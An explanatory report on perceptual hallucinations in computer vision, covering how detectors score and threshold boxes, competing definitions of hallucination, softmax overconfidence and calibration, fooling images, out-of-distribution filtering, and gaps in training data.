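# Perceptual hallucinations in computer vision systems

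## What a vision system outputs and what counts as a hallucination

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that turns images into statements about what they show, such as "there is a car here," "this face belongs to that person," or "the sign reads 30." Phones use it to sort photographs, factories use it to inspect parts, and some cars use it to detect pedestrians. Sometimes a system reports something that is not there, such as a pedestrian in an empty lane or a dog in a picture of a woman walking alone. Researchers call this a hallucination. Other mistakes include mislabeling an object that is there, such as calling a van a truck, and failing to detect one, such as a pedestrian. Telling these errors apart requires some knowledge of what the systems output and how people score it.

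### From a photograph to a list of boxes

A photograph of a street, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, might show a parked car, a woman on a crossing, and a tree whose shadow falls across the pavement. A computer stores the photograph as a grid of about two million pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. None of these numbers records whether a pixel belongs to the woman or the road.

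The program that finds her is an object detector, a model that outputs boxes around objects, each with a label and a confidence score. Most current detectors are neural networks, which do simple arithmetic in layers, each combining the numbers from the one before. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and shapes, and still later ones to whole arrangements, such as a dark disc under a curved metal edge. Engineers call these patterns features, and the network learns them during training rather than having them written by hand.

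The detector uses the features to score many candidate boxes spread over the image. Many designs compute an "objectness" score, which measures how strongly a box's contents resemble an object of any kind rather than background, along with a score for each label the detector can assign. These are turned into a confidence score between 0 and 1, often through a function called softmax, which can give high values even for inputs unlike anything in training. Several boxes usually cover the same object, so many detectors then keep the highest-scoring box and discard its near-duplicates.

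The last step is to apply a threshold, the score above which the system treats an output as a finding. Suppose the street photograph yields "car, 0.97", "person, 0.91" and "person, 0.56", and the last box is around the tree's shadow. The system reports two people if the threshold is 0.5 and one if it is 0.6. The network's computation is the same in both cases, so the engineer's choice of threshold determines whether the second "person" is passed on to the rest of the system.

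*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a detector as a function *f* that takes an image *I* and returns a set of pairs (*b*, *y*), where *b* is a box and *y* is a label from a fixed list. For a detector trained on KITTI, a collection of driving images, the list includes car, van and truck but not camel. If a camel walks into the street, then unless someone has built in another option, the detector can only leave it out or label it as something else.

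### Training, and what the network learns from

To train a detector, people first draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and label each box. The training program runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the human boxes, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring the next output a little closer. It repeats this many thousands of times.

The training distribution is the population of images from which the network learns, with their relative frequencies. The frequencies matter as much as the contents, because a collection may include snow but so little of it that the network gets almost no training on white roads. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training data did not cover at all, like the camel. Training also rewards only agreement with the labels, so the network can learn to use any regularity in the pictures that helps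 its output match them, whether or not that regularity has much to do with the object.

### Scoring the output

To grade a detector, researchers run it on labelled images kept out of training and compare its boxes with the boxes drawn by people. The two rarely match exactly, so researchers need a way to judge whether a box is close enough. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together.

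Suppose the box a person drew around the woman on the crossing is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000. The detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000, the two boxes together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, and the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000, or 0.6. Under the common rule that 0.5 is enough, the detection counts as correct. If the detector's box sits 20 pixels to the right instead, the IoU falls to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33, and the scorer counts two errors, a false positive for the unmatched box and a miss for the woman.

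Over a whole test set, precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it reports. If a test set holds 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, precision is 80/90 (89%) and recall is 80/100 (80%). Raising the threshold might leave only 60 boxes, 58 of them correct. Precision would rise to 97%, but recall would fall to 58% because the higher threshold removed 22 correct boxes along with 8 incorrect ones.

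How much this matters depends on the use. In a photo album, the "person" in the tree's shadow only adds one picture of an empty pavement to a search for people. In a car, the same box with the same score can trigger the brakes when a truck is close behind. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the false detection, but it also removes the detection of a real pedestrian in a dark coat who scored 0.56, which is another mistake that is minor in an album but serious in a car.

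Mean average precision, the standard metric for detectors, is not much help in measuring hallucinations. To calculate it, researchers plot precision against recall as the confidence threshold changes, take the area under the curve for each label, and average over the labels. Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021), in *Hallucination in Object Detection*, point out that low-confidence detections of absent objects barely affect this number, and that the field had largely ignored the problem as a result. They had inspection in mind, where a false detection is worse than a missed one. If the software overlooks a part that is present, a human has to check. If it reports a missing part as present, an incomplete product goes to the customer, or damaged road infrastructure goes unrepaired.

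To measure this, they built DelftBikes, a set of 10,000 bicycle photographs in which annotators marked 22 parts, including the place where a missing saddle or lamp would have been. They trained three popular detectors on 8,000 of the photographs, using only the parts that were present, and counted how often each reported a missing part in the other 2,000. When position was ignored, RetinaNet and YOLOv3 reported almost 80% of the missing parts and Faster R-CNN reported 32%. When the box also had to overlap the expected place with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5, RetinaNet and YOLOv3 reported about 20% and Faster R-CNN 14%.

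They then proposed a score that uses the recall of present parts, R<sup>P</sup>, which should be high, and the recall of missing parts, R<sup>M</sup>, which should be low:

F = (1 + β²) · R<sup>P</sup> · (1 − R<sup>M</sup>) / (β² · (1 − R<sup>M</sup>) + R<sup>P</sup>)

With β at 0.1, which they chose in order to make a hallucinated part ten times as costly as an overlooked one, Faster R-CNN scored 0.72 and RetinaNet 0.38. On average precision the two were about level. (At that setting the formula comes out very close to 1 − R<sup>M</sup>, so it is almost a pure measure of hallucination.)

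The 80% figure needs some care because Kayhan and colleagues counted hidden parts as "missing" along with absent ones. In their data, 14% of all parts were hidden and 19.5% were absent, so many of the "missing" parts were on the bicycle, some of them partly in view. The paper also does not state the confidence threshold used for the counts, and a low threshold would inflate them. Even so, the finding that two detectors with the same grade can differ so much in how often they report absent things seems solid.

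### The kinds of error

Instead of boxes, some systems return a new image, such as an enlarged or sharpened one. Others, called vision-language models, take images and text and answer in text. All three kinds of output can be wrong about the street photograph.

| Kind of error | In the street photograph |
|---|---|
| Invented object | A "person" box around the tree's shadow |
| Wrong label | A "truck" box around the parked car |
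| Miss | No box around the woman on the crossing |
| Invented image detail | An enlargement shows crisp digits on the car's blurred number plate, and they are the wrong digits |
| False description in words | The caption reads "a woman walks her dog", and there is no dog |

Researchers do not agree on which of these rows deserve the word hallucination, partly because the word began with another meaning.

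### A word that changed sides

Early uses of "hallucination" in this field described something engineers wanted. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, set out to clean up fingerprint images, in which sweat pores leave holes in the ridges and false bridges join one ridge to the next. He planned to build a network that would produce clean, fingerprint-like stripes from random input, then modify it so that a real, noisy print would bring out the nearest clean pattern. The "hallucination" was the production of stripes from random input. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"*, an essay in favour of the word, traces it back further, to 1970s models of biological neurons.

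The use of "hallucination" that stuck in computer vision came from work on faces. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 1999) described a program that learns what faces look like in fine detail and uses this to enlarge small ones. In the conference version, Baker and Kanade (2000) turned a few images of 12 by 16 pixels, barely recognisable as a face, into one of 96 by 128. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated", they wrote, describing a success. They acknowledged that the enlargement added no new information, but expected it to make viewers much more confident about whether they knew the face. They counted this as a benefit, though it seems less of one if the added detail is wrong.

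In the 2010s, researchers began using "hallucination" to describe errors. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, point to 2017 work on machine translation, where systems produced fluent sentences unrelated to the source text. They also describe a parallel change in vision, where the word came to mean objects that a captioning program or detector reported but that were absent. The older sense is still in use, so a paper on "face hallucination" may be describing an intended function rather than an error.

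Maleki and colleagues also searched fourteen databases for definitions of hallucination and collected 333, but found no agreement among them. Their search mostly covers text, because they kept only definitions that concern language models and excluded face hallucination. Definitions in vision are inconsistent too.

### Three definitions and a proposal to unify them

According to Kayhan and colleagues, a detector hallucinates when it detects an object that is absent from the scene, regardless of how high or low its confidence score is.

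Wu and colleagues use "hallucination" for confident but nonsensical or irrelevant predictions on out-of-distribution inputs. They count the boxes that a detector still reports, after any filtering, on images that contain nothing from its list of labels. A camel labeled as a car is therefore a hallucination, even though the camel is real and the box may fit it well. The count is reliable only if someone has checked that the images contain no objects from the list. Wu and colleagues found that in widely used test sets, up to 13% of the objects in supposedly unfamiliar images belonged to familiar classes, so a correct detection of a car could be counted as a hallucination.

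Work on vision-language models uses a third definition, based on whether the image supports the text. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) define hallucination as content that the image does not support or that contradicts it. They include invented things, wrong descriptions of real things, misread text and wrong counts. They exclude omissions, as well as hedged phrases such as "it looks like", which they regard as good behaviour. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides such errors into perceptual hallucinations (claims about content that is not in the image) and semantic ones (wrong relations, attributes or interpretations of content that is).

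It can be hard to distinguish an invention from a wrong description of something real. In one example from Mickus and colleagues, a model asked what the black sheep in a photograph was doing wrongly answered that it was grazing with its head down. All three human annotators marked this as an invention, though they disagreed about which words to mark. Another model, which the researchers used to pre-sort the answers, had classified it as a wrong description of something real. Both readings are defensible because the model invented the grazing but attributed it to a sheep that was in the photograph.

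In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to combine all such definitions into one. An evaluator specifies a reference world (what is true), a view (which part of that world bears on the input), and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. The scheme applies to detectors without much trouble. Each box is a claim that an object of a given class is at that location, and the reference world is the scene when the image was taken. A missed object produces no claim, so it cannot be a hallucination. Liu and colleagues set aside claims whose truth is unknown, whereas Mickus and colleagues count factual claims that nobody can verify from the image, so two benchmarks could score the same caption differently for that reason alone. The scheme does not distinguish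 an invented object from a wrong label, because both are false claims.

### Whether to keep the word

Many people would rather drop the term "hallucination". According to the Center for Humanities Computing's summary, *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo argued that the term is imprecise and may stigmatise, and that narrower labels such as "hasty generalization" would give engineers more information about what went wrong. As Maleki and colleagues report it, the argument is that AI has no sensory perception, that its errors come from data and prompts rather than from a missing stimulus, and that the metaphor ties a software fault to schizophrenia. Another objection, in Undark (2023), is that a language model has neither sense impressions nor beliefs. An article from United Nations University adds the complaint that a term from human psychology obscures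 a technical flaw. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, also reject the popular replacements, including "confabulation" and "bullshitting".

Most of this criticism is aimed at chatbots, and part of it doesn't fit vision systems well. A detector receives input from a sensor, so reporting a person where there is only a shadow is much closer to the psychological idea of hallucination than inventing a court case is. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) defends its use of the word on these grounds, as consistent with the idea of perception without an external stimulus. The objection about minds still applies, because a detector doesn't experience the person it reports and a score of 0.56 is not a belief.

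The better argument for keeping the word "hallucination" is practical. "False positive" is too broad, since under standard scoring it also covers a duplicate box or one drawn 20 pixels off, and it does not naturally describe invented pixels or sentences. "Fabrication", an alternative listed by Maleki and colleagues, is little better because it suggests intent. The engineering literature also already uses "hallucination" for these failures.

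This report therefore keeps the word "hallucination", without implying that the system has an inner life, and uses it only for an output that includes visual content (an object, a part or a detail) that the scene does not contain. The shadow-person, the wrong digits on the number plate and the dog in the caption all qualify. A real object with the wrong name, such as the camel labelled as a car, is a misclassification, and the counts of Wu and colleagues can mix the two kinds of error. A real object that the system fails to report is a miss. A newer word, "mirage", covers answers about an image that nobody supplied. Under this definition, an enlargement program that happens to guess a face's missing detail correctly has not hallucinated, even though Baker and Kanade would have said that it had. Without a sharper photograph of the same face, nobody can tell whether the guess was correct.

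## Why a model gives confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Adding camels to the training images would let the car, van and truck detector recognise the camel in the street, but it would still give a confident wrong answer for the next unfamiliar object. This happens partly because of how a standard classifier turns its calculations into a confidence score, which is the same whatever the training data contain.

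### From raw scores to confidence

The simplest case is an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture. Its last layer computes a raw score for each class it knows, and these scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts them into shares:

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub>) / [exp(z<sub>1</sub>) + exp(z<sub>2</sub>) + … + exp(z<sub>K</sub>)]

Here z<sub>k</sub> is the raw score of class k, K is the number of classes, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The shares add up to 1, and the largest is the confidence score.

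Suppose a picture of a camel gets raw scores of 6 for car, 2 for van and 1 for truck. The exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5, so "car" receives 403.4 / 413.5, or 97.6%. Van and truck share the other 2.4%, and "none of these" gets nothing because the formula divides the full 100% among the three listed classes.

The 97.6% therefore means that "car" fits the picture much better than "van" or "truck" does, not that "car" fits well. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, so subtracting 10 from each, which gives −4, −8 and −9, still produces 97.6% for "car". A picture that scores badly for every class can thus still be classified as a car with high confidence.

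The result is also very sensitive to the size of the gaps between the scores. Doubling the scores to 12, 4 and 2 keeps the same ranking and adds no information about the picture, but it raises the share for "car" to 99.96%. If these shares were real probabilities, the chance of an error would have fallen from about 1 in 41 to about 1 in 2,600.

### Why training pushes the scores up

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty equal to −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. For a picture of a car, the penalty is 0.025 if the network assigns 97.6% to "car" and 0.0004 if it assigns 99.96%. In this example, doubling the network's scores for all the classes raises the probability from the first figure to the second. This cuts the penalty about 65 times without making the network any better at telling cars from vans.

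However, larger scores raise the penalty when the answer is wrong. If the picture shows a van, doubling the scores raises the penalty from 4.0 to 8.0. With these numbers, doubling the scores lowers the average penalty only if the network gets fewer than about 1 picture in 160 wrong. It would probably make more mistakes than that on new pictures. But a large network often ends up making almost no mistakes on its training pictures, and then nearly every increase in the scores lowers the penalty.

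*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) analyzes linear classifiers, which compute each score as a weighted sum of the inputs. It proves that if some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, training with cross-entropy makes the weights grow without limit, because no finite weights minimize the loss. Their direction settles on the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. *Position* (2026), a paper on how machine-learning research should be done, notes that later work extended the result to a family of deep networks and found the predicted trend in small image classifiers. In practice the scores stay finite because engineers stop training at some point and often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

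Overconfidence comes from minimizing cross-entropy on a finite training set that the network can fit completely, not from cross-entropy alone. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that minimizing cross-entropy would give perfectly reliable probabilities if the training data were unlimited. Even then, a model trained on street photographs would be guaranteed to give reliable probabilities only for street photographs.

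### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence scores and the share of its outputs that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose one bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 51 (85%) are right, and another holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 65%, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

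*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made this a standard concern. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes. LeNet made more mistakes, but its calibration error was 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for the ResNet. Greater depth, greater width and weaker weight decay were all associated with worse calibration, although the researchers did not claim to have shown causes. Their training curves fit the explanation above. Late in training, the ResNet's error on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on them got worse, so its probabilities were deteriorating even as its labels improved.

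They recommended a simple repair called temperature scaling. An engineer divides every raw score by one number, T, before applying softmax, and chooses T so that the probabilities fit a set of labelled pictures held out from training. If T is 2, the scores 6, 2 and 1 become 3, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence drops from 97.6% to 82.1%. The division never changes which label scores highest. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a larger network on ImageNet (a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) from 5.5% to 1.9%.

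A correction of this kind makes the scores more accurate on average, but it cannot separate two cases that have the same score. The tree's shadow and the pedestrian in the dark coat, both at 0.56 in the earlier example, would receive the same new score.

Newer studies have found that not every network is overconfident. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families and found that several recent designs, especially ones that do not use convolutions (the sliding filters of older vision networks), were both accurate and well calibrated. Pretraining one family on more pictures, from 1.3 million up to 300 million, improved its accuracy but had no consistent effect on its calibration, which suggests that a network's design affects calibration more than the amount of data does.

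Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that some later models are underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet test pictures correctly but had a calibration error of 9.4% because its confidence was too low. These models looked better calibrated on blurred or otherwise altered pictures only because such changes raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset the initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean pictures, removed that offset. At the two most severe levels of image corruption, it left the EVA model worse calibrated than no correction did. On medical images the ranking of designs changed again, with convolutional networks ahead.

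Models are not always overconfident on familiar images, but overconfidence tends to grow as images move away from the training data. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) reports a similar result for seven models that reconstruct a scene in 3D and assign a confidence to every pixel. All seven were overconfident wherever the true geometry was available for comparison, and most overconfident where their confidence was highest. When the researchers trained a model's confidence output to the optimum of its training loss, it was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on new ones.

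### Far from the training data

A very common kind of neural network, the ReLU network, eventually becomes more confident in its answers as inputs move farther from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and ordinary layers divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a straight-line function of the input. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing number moves the input outward along a straight line, which crosses a limited number of regions and then enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each class score changes at a constant rate. Unless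 two classes tie for the highest rate, one score's lead over the others grows without limit. If three scores grow by 3, 2 and 1 per step, softmax gives the top class a probability of 66.5% after one step and 99.995% after ten.

The theorem applies if the network is piecewise linear and no two classes depend on the input in exactly the same way within any of its linear regions. Trained networks almost always meet the second condition. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number then brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing the scores by a fixed T only means that the multiplier must be larger. Rejecting low-confidence outputs doesn't help either, because these outputs have high confidence.

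Softmax alone does not cause high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, an older design that computes scores from the distance between the input and stored training examples. When an input is far from all the examples, every score shrinks towards zero and softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities. The network still has to choose a class, but the confidence score shows that the choice is arbitrary.

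It is less clear, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, how much the theorem matters for real cameras. Pixel values have a maximum, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data. The proof also doesn't cover transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear functions. The paper's experiments are therefore more informative about ordinary images than the proof is. A network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) had an average confidence of 95% on its own test pictures, 80% on photographs of house numbers, and 83% on smoothed random noise. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers. But the effect was uneven, and a network trained on handwritten digits averaged only 46% confidence on noise.

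They then tried to fix this by adding noise images to the training and penalising confident answers to them, including answers to the variant of each image that a search found to produce the most confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers dropped from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on familiar pictures. Its confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show other things. The training reduced confidence on images that look nothing like the training pictures, but not on similar-looking pictures of unfamiliar things, such as camels.

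### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave an earlier and more famous demonstration in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of images and keeps a changed image whenever the network gives it a higher score for some class than it gave any earlier image. In fewer than 50 rounds, the algorithm produced images that looked like static but that a digit classifier labelled as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

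The algorithm had more difficulty with ImageNet. When it altered pixels independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 22% after 20,000 rounds, though 45 classes reached 99%. A second version, which generated regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds. Some of these patterns had features of the labeled object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons, but nobody would have named them without the label.

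Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this happens because a classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the small area where the training pictures lie. This fits the softmax arithmetic, which gives an image deep inside the "baseball" region a high score even if it is far from any picture of a real baseball. A model that also estimated how likely an image was to occur could discount such cases, but in 2014 no such model could handle pictures as complex as ImageNet's.

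One remedy is to add a "none of these" class and retrain the network with images evolved to fool it in that class. A digit classifier was as easy to fool after 15 rounds of this retraining as before. On ImageNet, one round cut the network's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. The network may have achieved much of this gain by learning what computer-generated patterns look like, since it also put 64% of recognisable pictures made with the same technique into the new class.

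The experiment shows that a network can give a score of 99.99% to a picture with nothing recognisable in it. It doesn't show how often a camera will capture such an image by accident, because the networks are old and a search had to find the images. People can also create false objects on purpose in the street, for example by projecting them onto the road.

### Objectness and filters in detectors

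Object detectors can partly avoid the forced choice among known classes. Most of their candidate boxes contain no object, so they have to be trained to discard those boxes, in many designs by giving them a low objectness score.

The detector learns "background" from the same photographs as everything else, mostly from road, sky, walls and leaves. A camel has legs, an outline and a texture distinct from its surroundings, so its objectness can be high, and the detector then chooses among the labels it has. In Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors in the bicycle experiment, the first stage passes on a fixed number of the highest-ranking boxes, so some go through even if none is good. The second stage also scores "background", but as Wu and colleagues explain, standard versions ignore that score and report the best-scoring object class.

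Engineers can add a filter after the detector to catch out-of-distribution inputs. The filter gives each box a second score for how much its contents differ from the known classes, and relabels the box "unknown" if that score passes a threshold. The simplest filter uses the softmax confidence. A better one, called k-nearest neighbours, measures how far the network's features for the box are from those of known objects. This restores some of the behaviour of radial basis function networks, because the decision depends on distance from familiar examples.

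Researchers usually set a filter's threshold so that it keeps 95% of detections on familiar images, then report the share of unfamiliar objects it lets through. Wu and colleagues tested a YOLO detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 everyday classes, and found that the softmax filter let through 72% of unfamiliar objects and the nearest-neighbours filter 54%.

Some of those apparent failures came from the familiar objects, mentioned earlier, in the standard "unknown" set. Wu and colleagues searched for them with a separate detector, which found 220 in 104 of the 1,852 images. Removing those images lowered the reported failure rate by 9.9 percentage points for the PASCAL-VOC model and by 5.6 for a model trained on BDD-100K, a large collection of driving images. These figures are estimates because the separate detector also makes mistakes, but a decrease is plausible,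 and the flaw affected every earlier result on that benchmark.

Filters also score poorly because some birds in PASCAL-VOC have such unusual shapes or colours that the filter rated them stranger than most unknown objects. Keeping 95% of familiar detections then requires a loose threshold, which lets more unknown objects through. Without these outliers, the failure rate of the nearest-neighbours method fell from 54% to 45%. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting both figures. The higher figure seems the better guide to use in the field, because systems there will also encounter unusual-looking birds.

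### Labelling near misses as background

Since filters let about half of the errors through, Wu and colleagues also changed the detector. They collected about 2,000 pictures of things that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and treated every object in these pictures as background. They then fine-tuned the detector (trained it a little further) on these pictures and its original data for 20 passes. This resembles the noise training of Hein and colleagues, but it uses lookalikes instead of noise, so it addresses the cases where noise training had failed.

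The test used two new sets of 1,000 images each, both screened for known classes. One set contained objects similar to the known classes, and the other contained very different objects or none. Any box with a confidence of at least 0.25 counted as an error. The table gives the combined results on both sets for three detectors trained on BDD-100K, with the nearest-neighbour filter.

| Detector | Original | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
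|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 1,367 | 734 (−46%) | 218 (−84%) | 127 (−91%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 4,210 | 2,115 (−50%) | 636 (−85%) | 374 (−91%) |
| RT-DETR | 4,365 | 2,660 (−39%) | 1,393 (−68%) | 765 (−82%) |

In their abstract, Wu and colleagues attribute a 91% reduction for YOLO to fine-tuning, but the counts show that fine-tuning alone achieves 84% and that reaching 91% also requires the filter. Fine-tuning still contributes much more, since the filter removes only another 91 boxes after it. On PASCAL-VOC, fine-tuning alone achieved a smaller reduction for YOLO (67%), and adding the filter raised it to 86%.

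The starting numbers look worse at the threshold of 0.25 than they would at a stricter one. Before fine-tuning, YOLO's errors on the similar objects had an average confidence of 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed many of them. Many of the errors were also misclassifications rather than hallucinations.

Wu and colleagues report that fine-tuning made the YOLO model worse at detecting real objects, lowering its mean average precision by about one percentage point from a starting score of only about 26. Scores for small and heavily hidden objects hardly changed, but the score for small objects was below 3 to begin with, so it had little room to fall. Near-miss pictures that were closer in meaning to the known classes suppressed more errors but also reduced precision more.

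A small drop in mean average precision can hide a larger drop in recall. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues changed Faster R-CNN to discard a box whenever "background" has the highest score. On BDD-100K, precision rose from 61% to 76% and mean average precision fell by only 1.2 points, but recall fell from 72% to 64%, so the detector missed about 77 more of every 1,000 real objects. Their examples of missed objects include a distant, partly hidden car and small objects in poor light.

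Engineers set the filter to keep 95% of familiar detections, so it discards the other 5%. Wu and colleagues count nearly 200,000 predictions on 10,000 ordinary BDD-100K images, or about 20 per image, so the filter discards roughly one box per image, although some of those boxes would have been wrong anyway. When added to the fine-tuned YOLO model, it removes one false detection in every 22 unfamiliar images. That tradeoff seems poor unless unfamiliar objects are common or an error on one is very harmful.

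### Whether abstaining solves the problem

A filter abstains by marking a box "unknown", which still indicates that something is there, while a fine-tuned detector that has learned to treat the object as background outputs nothing for it.

In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a driving model produced more than 1,000 "pedestrian" boxes on a set of horse pictures. Fine-tuning it on only 100 pictures of horses labelled as background reduced the number to about 300. This is a clear success by the study's measure, but for a car approaching a horse, "pedestrian" was a useful mistake because it would have given the car a reason to brake. If the model treats the horse as background, some other part of the system has to detect the large animal in the road.

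Abstaining works best where a person or another system can take over. Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network's confidence is low, and that a diagnostic system should hand the case to a doctor. A photo album can leave the picture unlabeled. A moving car has no neutral option, because carrying on is also a decision, and the right threshold for abstaining depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For the car, "unknown object ahead" is much more useful than no report at all. A simple count of false detections scores the two as equally good, which seems a mistake.

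Even with both fine-tuning and the filter, the PASCAL-VOC model labelled a white tiger cub as a cat, a plant with a bird-like outline as a bird, and a clothed bear sculpture as a person. These objects share real visual features with the known classes, so neither a low objectness score nor distance from the training examples identifies them as unfamiliar. A stricter threshold might remove these errors, but it would also remove more of the unusual birds and half-hidden cars that the detector had labelled correctly.

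## Gaps and errors in the training data

Wu and colleagues removed most of a driving model's false "pedestrian" boxes on horses by adding 100 pictures of horses to its training data. They did not change the network's design, so much of the fault must have been in the original training pictures. The term "inadequate data", often used to explain errors like this, covers four different faults.

| Fault in the data | What the model learns | Usual error |
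|---|---|---|
| No pictures of a condition, such as snow at night | Features that work only in the conditions it has pictures of | Misses and wrong labels in the new condition |
| Too few pictures of a rare case, such as wheelchair users | To prefer the common label when a picture is unclear | The rare case gets the common label, or none |
| No pictures of lookalikes, such as a coat on a stand | A loose rule that lookalikes also satisfy | False positives, including hallucinations |
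| Wrong or missing labels | The annotators' mistakes, if they follow a pattern | The same wrong labels, and misses of whatever annotators skipped |

A lack of lookalikes in the training data is the most direct cause of hallucinations. The other faults mostly cause misclassifications and misses, although a missing label in a test set can make a correct detection look like a hallucination.

### New places

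In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how well a model performs on pictures from places missing from its training data. They used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Nobody chooses the shot, and the background hardly changes at each site but differs between sites.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" uses a collection of 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. An image classifier was trained on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten of the sites, then tested on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same ten and on pictures from nine other sites. With whole pictures, it got 19.1% wrong at the familiar sites and 41.0% wrong at the new ones. With pictures cropped to the animal, which removes most of the background, it got 8.1% and 19.6% wrong. Cropping more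 than halved the error rates, but the classifier was still more than twice as likely to be wrong at a new site. The mix of species was similar in both sets of test pictures, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

Finding the animals was easier than identifying them. A detector's mean average precision was about 77% at familiar sites and 71% at new ones, and the gap almost disappeared when Beery and colleagues used only the most confident detection from each burst of frames. But at a threshold low enough to find 95% of the animals, only about 1% of the detectors' boxes were correct. In one burst from a new site, the classifier labelled a bobcat as a cat in all three frames, with an average confidence of 0.82.

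Beery and colleagues estimate that a class needs 10,000 training examples to reach the same error rate at new sites as it reaches with 500 at familiar ones. The factor of 20 is rough because it comes from lines fitted to widely scattered points. In a more direct test, extra pictures from the same sites also helped little at new ones, where accuracy was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% after training on a quarter, half and all of the pictures from each site. More surprisingly, going from two training sites to ten also made little difference, though they expected that many more than ten would narrow the gap between new and familiar sites. Researchers still use these pictures to study changes of location. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti.

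### Rare cases and unusual poses

Training with cross-entropy leads a network to take account of how common each class is. Suppose the training pictures contain 99 cyclists for every wheelchair user, and a blurred shape in a new picture is ten times as typical of a wheelchair user as of a cyclist. The odds that it is a wheelchair user are then 10 to 99, so a perfectly calibrated network would give "wheelchair user" a probability of about 9%. That is correct for streets with the same mix of people as the training pictures, but far too low at a hospital entrance, where wheelchair users are more common. Rare cases also have little influence on training, because ten pictures in 10,000 usually make up only a small part of the average penalty.

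An object can also be common but rarely photographed in a particular pose. Pictures in ImageNet often show chairs upright and against typical backgrounds. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with random instructions for the object's rotation, the background and the camera angle. They collected 50,000 pictures of 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Most of the objects are centred and in full view, which should make them easier to recognise. Even so, the performance of models trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018), dropped by 40–45%. To prevent models from adapting to the test, the researchers released no matching training set and forbade anyone to train on the pictures.

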